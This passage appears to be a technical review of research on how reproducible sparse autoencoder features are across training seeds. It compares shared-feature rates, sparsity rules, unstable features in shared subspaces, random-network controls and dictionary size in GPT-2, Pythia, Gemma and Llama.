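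Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs to see whether latents without a counterpart in one other run would have one in further runs. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the eight other runs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be unmatched, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

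The 30% figure comes from Llama SAEs with 131,072 latents. These SAEs are no more overcomplete than the Pythia ones. Paulo and Belrose report 36 latents per dimension for all their SAEs, but the sizes they state give about 32 for Llama and 43 for Pythia. On Pythia, the shared fraction fell when they added latents or raised k, the number of active latents. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

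The effect of k is evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of disagreement between runs. SAEs with a smaller k are sparser, and sparser SAEs show more absorption. If absorption were the main cause, runs with a small k should disagree most, but they agreed best. This fits the hand-worked example, in which every run learned the same merged atom. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, though they caution that researchers have mostly used the available test on the residual stream.

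### Unshared latents with good explanations

Losing the unshared latents from one run to the next would matter little if they were meaningless, so Paulo and Belrose tested whether they were. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read 40 examples of each latent's activity and write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to pick out which of 200 text sequences activated the latent. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.80.

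Latents that reappeared in more runs had better explanations on average. Most poorly matched latents had low or average explanation scores, but some scored very well.

| Cosine | Latent in one run (score) | Its counterpart in another run (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | "The" and similar words in formal and legal text (0.91) | Punctuation and short linking words (0.46) |
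| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |

These pairs are not typical, because for cosines below 0.7 Paulo and Belrose chose latents with a high score in one run and a low score in the other. The examples show that one run can lack a clear latent that another run has. The SAE without that latent may still represent the information, since it could spread a concept such as legal citations over several latents, none of which closely resembles the original.

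### An average of 0.82 after a search over settings

Song and colleagues also used Pythia-160M, but trained their SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. They tried seven kinds of SAE at several sparsity settings and kept the setting with the highest average matched cosine (PW-MCC) for each kind. TopK scored highest, with 0.82 at k = 20.

They then checked whether similar atoms also have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each latent from its ten strongest examples, then rated the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. Each average rating below comes from 20 sampled pairs.

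| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Average similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The cosine therefore tracks meaning fairly well, but a single cut-off can misclassify individual pairs. In one pair with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, both latents responded to the word "yellow", and GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of their explanations 9 out of 10. Paulo and Belrose's rule would have counted the two latents as different features.

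Even at the most favourable setting in the table, 2,743 of the 16,383 pairs, or one in six, had a cosine below 0.58. An average of 0.82 can therefore include a substantial minority of latents that have no good counterpart.

### What could explain the difference

The two Pythia experiments are the best ones to compare because they use the same language model.

| | 42% shared | Average cosine of 0.82 |
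|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Weights compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Score | Share of latents with both cosines at 0.7 or more | Average cosine |
| Settings | A main setting, varied one factor at a time | The setting with the highest agreement |

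Changing the score doesn't make the results agree. About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs have a cosine above 0.58. Their average of 0.82 also gives a rough minimum for the share above the usual cut-off of 0.7. Even if every pair above 0.7 had a cosine of 1, more than half of all pairs would have to be above 0.7 to produce that average. The true share is probably well above that minimum, since few of the matches will be perfect.

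The conversion also works in the other direction, by estimating the average over all of Paulo and Belrose's pairs. Their pairs averaged 0.72 where the two pairings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't. The pairings agreed for at least 42% of the latents, so the overall average is between about 0.49 and 0.72, clearly below 0.82. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the reported averages may combine encoder and decoder cosines, and the encoder rows could be less alike than the atoms.

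Paulo and Belrose's encoder requirement probably explains some of the remaining gap, because it can reject pairs with the same atom but different encoder rows. But encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their SAEs, so the requirement is unlikely to reject most good matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, but they used the residual stream and compared only decoder atoms. In layer 7, 57% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs at a cosine of 0.7. Two runs therefore shared at least 0.57 × 0.95 ≈ 54% of their features on average, against 42% in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Both experiments used the same dictionary size, so something else must account for the difference, such as the encoder requirement, the type of activation or the number of active latents.

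The type of activation has no consistent effect on agreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement on MLP outputs than on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. Using the residual stream may therefore have raised the match Song and colleagues found on Pythia, though it would probably have lowered it on GPT-2.

Dictionary size could also contribute, since Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less when the SAEs had more latents. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' layer-7 SAEs for Pythia, doubling the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents made little difference. The share of features that reappeared in nearly every run rose from 51% to 57%, and the share that reappeared in almost none rose from 6% to 10%.

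Song and colleagues almost certainly raised their score by searching over settings. They tried values of k from 20 to 640 and kept 20. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that features were less stable at higher k. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features, those that reappear in at most 5% of other runs, rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. If a user picks k for good reconstruction instead, the agreement between runs may be much lower than 0.82. Training length can't explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, because they trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased it.

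Choosing k by agreement is reasonable if k has a correct value. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each input combined 8 of 40 known features. The SAEs recovered the true features best at k = 8. Recovery fell steeply at smaller k, because the SAE had to merge or omit features, and more gently at larger k, because the extra latents allowed near-duplicates. On real activations, nobody knows the correct k. A very small k can also produce high agreement on an incomplete set of features, as Song and colleagues point out, so the dictionary with the highest PW-MCC may not be the most accurate.

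Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Song and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B cast doubt on this as a general rule. With 65,536 latents on the residual stream after layer 12, TopK reached a match of 0.79, almost the same as on the much smaller Pythia. The best k was 80, so the smallest k tested doesn't always give the highest agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same model, layer number and dictionary size, and found that only 2.4% of features were unstable. Neither result comes from a model as large as Llama 8B or a dictionary of 131,072 latents, so the 30% figure may still reflect a real effect of scale.

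No experiment has yet varied the type of activation, dictionary size, k and encoder requirement one at a time. Doing so would require new training runs. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the measure would take little compute, because Paulo and Belrose have published their trained SAEs. It would mean computing PW-MCC for those SAEs and the two-sided 0.7 count for Song and colleagues'.

### Rare latents agree less

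Some latents fire on about half of all tokens and others on fewer than one in a million. Song and colleagues sorted their matched pairs by how often the latents fire, using the lower of the two frequencies in each pair. These are the results for TopK on Pythia.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
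| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest latents have so few pairs that they hardly affect the overall average. But for someone looking for an unusual concept, 0.51 is more relevant than 0.82. The rare latents' cosines had a standard deviation of 0.28, so some match well and others hardly at all.

One likely cause is too little training. A latent learns from the reconstruction error only when it fires. At 0.1 to 2.4 activations per million tokens, it would fire on between 50 and 1,200 of the 500 million training tokens. A rare feature also contributes little to the total loss, so an inaccurate atom for it barely raises the loss. Longer training should give the latent more activations to learn from, but it may not correct errors that have so little effect on the loss.

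Sorting pairs by the lower of their two latents' frequencies may exaggerate the trend. Suppose a latent that fires 1,000 times per million tokens has no counterpart, and the algorithm pairs it with one that fires once per million. The pair then counts as rare, although one of its members is not. Poor pairings between latents with very different frequencies therefore tend to end up in the table's upper rows, among the rare latents.

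Paulo and Belrose avoided this by using each latent's frequency in one run only. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that every run had found. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. In all three studies, the rarest latents were the least reproducible, but frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether an individual latent will reappear.

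### L1 or TopK

Some evidence from before 2025 suggested that seeds hardly mattered. Paulo and Belrose cite two studies for the finding that more than 90% of latents reappeared across seeds on GPT-2. In one of them, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at layer 6, using dictionaries that started with 46,080 atoms.

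Paulo and Belrose point to smaller dictionaries and the use of ReLU with L1 instead of TopK to explain the contrast with their own results. Size is a weak explanation for the SAEs of Braun and colleagues, which had 46,080 atoms, more than the 32,768 in the main Pythia experiment. Even the number of atoms still in use after training, about 26,000 in one SAE that their paper analyses closely, is not much smaller. Braun and colleagues also used a different measure, averaging the highest cosine of each atom without looking at the encoder. The sparsity rule remains a plausible cause. When Paulo and Belrose tested it on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at a similar number of active latents.

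Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with SAEs of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. In the table below, stable features are those that reappear in at least 95% of the other runs. HierarchicalTopK is a variant that trains one dictionary to work with several values of k at once.

| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
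| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, L1 was far more stable than TopK but captured about six percentage points less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because L1 with 91 active latents had about a ninth as many unstable features as TopK with 32, even though they captured nearly the same variance. JumpReLU was also more stable than TopK when both captured 90.2%. In both comparisons, the more stable SAE needed more active latents to reach the same reconstruction. The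 ranking of L1, JumpReLU and TopK stayed the same when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cosine cut-off.

Song and colleagues found the opposite order for L1 and TopK. They also compared three other types of SAE. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their values, with an L1 penalty to limit how many are active. P-Anneal SAEs start with an L1 penalty and gradually change it to be more like a count of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so that the first latents must reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves.

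| Type of SAE | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Different measures can't account for the reversal, so the two studies' L1 dictionaries themselves must have differed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs with 62 active latents, 81% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The average best cosine was therefore at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.54, even if every other match scored zero. This minimum is above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues report for L1 on Pythia. One-to-one pairing can give a lower value than nearest-neighbour matching, but the two have given similar results on real SAEs.

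Rare and dead latents probably explain much of this difference. In Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs for Pythia, many latents fired extremely rarely or never, and the most common cosine was close to zero. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. If the working latents matched at 0.85 and the dead ones at 0.10, half of the dictionary would have to be dead for the average to fall to 0.47. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs, only 0.3% of the features were unstable. Dead latents that stayed near their random starting directions would count as unstable, so these SAEs must have had almost none. This may be because they were trained with an auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents.

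Dead latents belong in the average if the goal is to measure how much of a trained dictionary is reproducible. But a latent that never fires doesn't represent a feature, so a low score caused by dead latents is weak evidence about whether L1 leads different runs to the same features. Reporting the average with and without them would show how much they matter.

Tuning is a weaker explanation. On Pythia, the best L1 setting was the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. But the best k for TopK was also at the sparse end of its range. On Gemma, the best L1 penalty lay inside the range, and L1 still trailed TopK by 0.22. The range of penalties alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though other training choices, such as the learning rate or the treatment of dead latents, could have put L1 at a disadvantage.

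The choice of language model may also matter. Both studies that found L1 more stable used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In their study, JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, moving it from second-last place to roughly level with BatchTopK. Model, layer, dictionary size and settings all changed between these two experiments, so a ranking from one setup is weak evidence about a sparsity rule in general. L1 SAEs can also match poorly, as most of the sampled pairs did in one layer of the image model DINOv2.

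Song and colleagues' simulations don't resolve the conflict either. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK matched the true atoms at 0.97, while L1 reached only 0.63, which may be little better than chance. The features in this simulation take negative values as often as positive ones. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so 16 of them can't represent both signs of all 16 features. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof allows negative values. If the simulated one did too, TopK had an advantage unrelated to how it enforces sparsity.

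An L1 penalty can break ties that a loose limit on active latents leaves open, but the uniqueness theorem applies to codes with exactly limited sparsity, which is a reason to prefer a hard limit. Which matters more in practice depends on the data and on how well training goes. On GPT-2, the evidence that L1 gives more reproducible dictionaries is fairly strong, because two groups found this independently and the result holds at matched reconstruction. For Pythia and Gemma, a fair test would train both kinds of SAE with the same method for reviving dead latents and compare them at equal explained variance as well as at equal sparsity.

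## Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2: unstable features within reproducible subspaces

Comparing two runs scores the whole dictionary but reveals little about any one feature, because a feature missing from the second run might have appeared in a third. To score features individually, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. These are the runs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 that gave 9.8% unstable and 52% stable features in the comparison of sparsity rules. The researchers also used these runs to study what the unstable features respond to, whether removing them affects the language model, and whether the unstable features of different runs have anything in common.

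### How often a feature comes back

The researchers choose one run as the anchor. For each of its atoms, they count how many of the other 95 runs contain an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and divide the count by 95. This fraction estimates the probability that the feature reappears in another run. With cut-offs of 5% and 95%, a feature is unstable if it has a match in at most 4 of the 95 runs and stable if it has a match in at least 91.

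The mean is about 0.75, so two runs share roughly three quarters of their features by this fairly lenient count. But some features reappear much more reliably than others. The distribution has a large peak near 100% and a smaller one near zero, with the remaining features spread thinly between them. If every feature had the same 75% chance of reappearing, nearly all would appear in 58 to 84 of the other runs.

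The exact sizes of the two groups depend on the cut-offs, which are conventions, and on the cosine threshold. Features close to a cut-off can be classified either way by chance. A feature with a true probability of 7%, for example, would count as unstable about one time in five. The cosine threshold matters more, because raising it turns stable features into unstable ones.

The share of unstable features also depends on the layer. With dictionaries of the same size, the share in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18, but in Pythia-160M it did not decline steadily.

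### Substrings and phrases

Unstable features tend to respond to different things from stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues generated and tested explanations of features in much the same way as Paulo and Belrose, using Qwen3-32B as the language model. Typical explanations of unstable features were "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el", while those of stable features included reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer" and expressions of uncertainty.

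The next table shows how often certain words appear in the explanations, counting only those that predicted activations with an accuracy above 0.7.

| Reappearance probability | Explanations | "substring" | "starting" | "phrase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,020 | 38.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% |
| 5% to 10% | 220 | 20.9% | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| 90% to 95% | 1,053 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 31.3% |
| 95% and above | 6,547 | 11.3% | 5.2% | 32.0% |

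Much of the change happens between the first two rows, so the focus on spelling is strongest in features that almost never come back.

Another language model can detect the difference. After reading 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the labels meant. However, half of the test explanations were for unstable features, while a real dictionary has about five stable features for every unstable one. If GPT-5 made the same proportion of errors in each group, about four in ten of the features it labelled unstable in a real dictionary would be stable. For the same reason, the word "substring" in an explanation doesn't reliably identify an unstable feature. The table implies that the word appears in the explanations of about 740 stable features and only about 400 unstable ones.

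### Removing features from the reconstruction

To measure how much a feature contributes, the researchers set its latent to zero and leave the rest of the SAE unchanged. They do this for a random group of features, then measure how much variance the reconstruction still explains and how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the model's activation at layer 7.

The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often and removing equal numbers would make the comparison unfair. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. However, stable features more often take very high values. The researchers repeated each comparison with ten random draws. They also ran a version that rescaled the reconstruction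 to its original length after the features were removed, in case the damage came only from the vector being shorter.

Despite the four-to-one ratio, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction error only modestly, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. This is partly because unstable features activate less often. The dictionary has about 1,600 of them, but each is active on only 0.18% of tokens. Of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 3 are unstable and about 38 are stable.

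Both results are averages over all tokens, which makes them a poor test of rare features. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it adds 2 to the prediction error on each of those tokens, a severe effect. The average error rises by only 0.00002. Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in Supreme Court citations could matter a great deal to someone studying legal text but have almost no effect on such an average. Unstable features also seem to help the SAE with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues briefly retrained a dictionary assembled from reproducible features, some of its atoms moved towards less reproducible directions.

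### Different atoms in the same subspace

Two runs can have no matching atoms and still cover the same directions. Let one run learn the three axes of an ordinary space and the other learn

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These are also three perpendicular unit vectors. The highest cosine between an atom of the first run and one of the second is 0.67, so by the usual cut-off the runs share no features. Yet the two sets of atoms span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for unstable features.

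They first measured how many dimensions the unstable atoms occupy. The singular values of a matrix whose columns are atoms show how strongly the atoms spread out along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, because the second direction is barely used. Since a small set of atoms can't span many dimensions, the researchers compared sets of equal size.

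| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.65 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.80 | 617 |

Unstable atoms are "lower-rank" only in comparison with stable ones. They still occupy 450 to 500 dimensions, which is well over half of the space.

The second test asks whether one run's unstable atoms predict where another run's lie. Let P be the projection onto the r leading directions of the first run's unstable atoms, and let the columns of X be the unstable atoms of the second run. The share of the second run's atoms that the first run's directions account for is

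‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

where the double bars denote the sum of all squared entries. In the three-dimensional example with r = 3, this share is 100% even though no atom has a match. On GPT-2, directions taken from one run accounted for another run's unstable atoms almost as well as that run's own leading directions did. This held at every r the researchers plotted, averaged over all pairs of runs.

A high share would mean little without that comparison, because even 450 randomly chosen dimensions capture 59% of a random vector's squared length on average. In a further test, more specific to unstable features, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from an atom's direction alone whether it is unstable. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of unstable atoms it finds with the share of atoms it labels unstable that are in fact unstable. F1 levelled off at about 0.73 for features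 that never reappeared and about 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. Calling every atom unstable would score only about 0.2. A classifier trained on one run did nearly as well on another, so the unstable atoms of different runs lie in recognisably the same part of the space.

The researchers interpret this as seed-dependent mixing, in which the subspace stays the same but each run divides it into atoms differently. Their tests give better support for the shared subspace than for the different divisions, because the leading directions would still agree and the classifier would still transfer if every run drew its unstable atoms at random from one fixed region. To show that two runs represent the same underlying features in different ways, the researchers would need to know those features.

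### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues simulated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. Each input was the sum of 8 features, all with strength 1. The team then trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 from several seeds.

Features in the plane are hard to separate because they can replace one another. Two features at 0° and 60° sum to a vector of length 1.73 at 30°, which a single atom at 30° can also produce. Such sums are common, since half of the inputs contain at least two features from the plane if the 8 features are drawn evenly and without repeats.

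The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true ones. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched their true counterparts poorly. Even so, the atoms learned for them had a lower effective rank than the others, and the subspaces they spanned in different runs were clearly more alike than expected by chance. The same contrast appeared when the researchers varied the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active features.

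If the simulation used the study's usual cut-off, a cosine of 0.7, the low figure of 25% means that many of the learned atoms point partly out of the plane, or that the atoms in each run bunch together in a few directions. Different arrangements within the plane can't explain the figure alone, because if another run had 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, one of them would lie within 46° of any given direction, close enough to match, more than 99% of the time. A plane needs only a few atoms, so the remaining latents may represent mixtures with ordinary features, which would differ from run to run.

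This problem is specific to small subspaces. With 20 random atoms in ten dimensions, about 85% of directions would have no atom within the cut-off, and in the hundreds of dimensions that GPT-2's unstable atoms occupy, chance matches would be very rare. Different choices of atoms within a shared subspace could therefore explain low reappearance more easily in GPT-2 than in the simulated plane.

The SAE had not lost the information about the 20 features altogether. On an input where one unstable latent with atom ĝ was active, the researchers subtracted the reconstruction ĥ from the input h and added ĝ back. If the SAE has represented all the ordinary features correctly, what remains is the true feature from the plane:

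h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g

Sorting these leftovers into 20 clusters gave directions considerably closer to the true features than the learned atoms were. The method requires knowing that there are 20 features. When the researchers put the improved directions back into the SAE, froze them and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the training objective did not favor the more accurate atoms.

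As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation shows that features sharing a low-dimensional subspace are enough to produce instability, but not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. Rare features that received little training, for example, could also fail to reappear.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

A shared subspace is easiest to explain if some concepts are inherently multi-dimensional. GPT-2 has such concepts at layer 7, the layer used for the 96 SAEs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructs. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order.

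They argue that an SAE is unlikely to represent such a circle with two atoms, because both would have to be active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty favours more atoms, each close to part of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this for the L1 penalty. They consider a concept whose values fill a sphere in its own subspace, and start with one atom along each axis. These atoms can already reconstruct every value exactly, but adding another still lowers the loss.

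A small example shows why. Let the loss be half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the latent values, and let the input be (1, 1). With atoms along the two axes, the penalty shrinks both latents from 1 to 0.9, leaving an error of (0.1, 0.1). An additional atom at 45° has a dot product of 0.14 with this error. Raising its latent slightly above zero therefore reduces the error term by about 0.14 per unit and increases the penalty by only 0.1 per unit, so using the atom lowers the total loss.

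The proof explains why one concept can attract many atoms, which gives different runs more ways to arrange them. It doesn't cover TopK, the rule used in the 96 SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi do have a second result that applies to any limit on active latents. If a concept has d dimensions and the code may use only k atoms, where k is less than d, then the number of atoms needed to keep the error below ε grows at least in proportion to

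(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle and a single active latent, halving the permitted error at least doubles the number of atoms needed. But with k = 64 the bound doesn't constrain a circle, because two active latents are enough to represent it. A TopK SAE might still split the circle up, since the 64 latents also have to cover everything else in the activation.

Bhalla and colleagues studied SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. For TopK SAEs, the outcome depended on k, the number of active latents. With very small k, the SAE shattered a shape, so that separate atoms covered separate pieces. Near k = 4, it captured the shape with a small group of atoms that spanned the shape's whole subspace. With larger k, it diluted the shape across many overlapping atoms, more than the shape's dimension required. Dilution would fit the finding that TopK runs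 agree less as k rises, because redundant atoms can be arranged in more ways, but this experiment didn't compare seeds.

SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were in the diluted state. Describing a shape well took many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that separate runs may tile the same shape differently. The most relevant evidence comes from a comparison of SAEs with different architectures. The SAEs' atoms matched only weakly, as did their codes on random text, but their codes lined up well on inputs from one particular shape. Different architectures should disagree at least as much as different seeds, so SAEs trained from different seeds plausibly preserve the shapes too. Some of this agreement is expected, though, because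 any SAE that reconstructs its input accurately has to preserve the shape somewhere in its code.

It is still unclear whether the unstable features in GPT-2 belong to such shapes. Their explanations are mostly about word fragments and capital letters, not days or years. Spelling could have its own subspace, with many overlapping directions for letters and their positions, but none of these studies traces an unstable feature to a particular multi-dimensional concept.

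### A network that has learned nothing

Features can look meaningful even when they come from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to predict whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent.

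For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in small models the random networks scored lower. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so that the same word never had the same representation twice. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, which is often enough for a latent to have a clear explanation.

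However, the latents differed in complexity. In the random networks, each latent tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a good average explanation score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something of interest in a trained model, and don't claim that they find nothing.

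Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this a dead-salmon control, after a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing any interpretability method on many randomised networks and trusting a result only if it stands out from what those networks produce.

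The trained and random networks did differ in how often features reappeared. The trained GPT-2 had a large share of stable features over a wide range of cosine cut-offs. In the random network this share was much smaller and most features were unstable, though many still had high explanation scores. The control is strong evidence that stable features in GPT-2 depend on something the network learned in training. It is less clear what that is, because training also changes how the activations are spread over their 768 dimensions, and this alone could make some directions easier to find again.

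In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues propose a "faithfulness filter" that would discard features that don't reappear across seeds. The filter would remove well-explained features of the kind found in the random network. It would keep an atom like Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent, which mixes a word with its first letter, as long as every run learns the same mixture. If unstable features are different views of a shared subspace, the filter would also discard atoms that represent something real about the model, just because each run divides the subspace differently.

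## Too many or too few latents: how dictionary size affects which features are learned

People training an SAE must choose the number of latents in advance, without knowing how many features the network has. With too few latents, different runs can learn different features even when the network's features are perpendicular and never occur together.

### Three features and two latents

Suppose each input is one of three equally common, perpendicular features of length 1. The SAE has no biases and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. If it learns features 1 and 2 but not feature 3, it reconstructs two thirds of the inputs perfectly and misses the rest completely, so the mean squared error is 1/3.

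It could also keep feature 1 and use the second latent for a mixture of the other two,

cos θ · f₂ + sin θ · f₃

The squared error is then sin² θ on feature 2 and cos² θ on feature 3. These add up to 1 for every θ, so the mean error is again 1/3, and no other pair of atoms does better. The best dictionaries form a continuous family, as they do for the evenly filled circle, even though these features are three separate points. One run may keep features 1 and 2 while another keeps 1 and 3, which gives a PW-MCC of only 0.5.

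The tie disappears when the features have unequal frequencies. If they make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the inputs, dropping the rarest gives a loss of 0.20, while using one latent for an equal mixture of the two rarer ones gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Every run that finds the best solution therefore keeps the two most common features.

With a long list of features, those just above and below the cutoff set by the number of latents are still nearly tied in frequency. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank, the features ranked 16,384 and 16,385 would differ in frequency by 0.006%. If an SAE could learn only one of them, that difference would have almost no effect on which one it learned.

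A decoder bias would reduce the error in the small example to zero. If the bias equals feature 3, the SAE can reconstruct that feature with no latent active, and each latent can replace it with one of the other two features. With four features and two latents, no bias can reduce the error to zero.

### Surplus and shortage with known features

Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, using as many latents as true features, twice as many, and a tenth as many. In the table, recovery is the average cosine similarity between the learned atoms and their paired true features, and agreement is the PW-MCC between runs.

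| Case | Latents | True features | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Matched, L1 | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | About the same |
| Surplus, TopK | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Shortage, TopK | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The rows don't isolate the effect of size, because the matched runs also had fewer active features per input. The negative feature values discussed earlier also make the L1 score hard to interpret. The L1 runs reached 0.72 during training before falling to 0.63, so continued training on that loss made the dictionary less accurate.

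In the surplus case, recovery counts only the best latent for each feature, so it covers 80 of the 160 latents, while agreement covers all 160. For example, with two features and three latents, one run might learn feature 1 twice and feature 2 once, while another does the reverse. Both runs recover both features, but one-to-one pairing has to match the spare copy of feature 1 with the spare copy of feature 2, at a cosine of 0, so the PW-MCC is 0.67. Nearest-neighbour matching would find a perfect counterpart for every latent.

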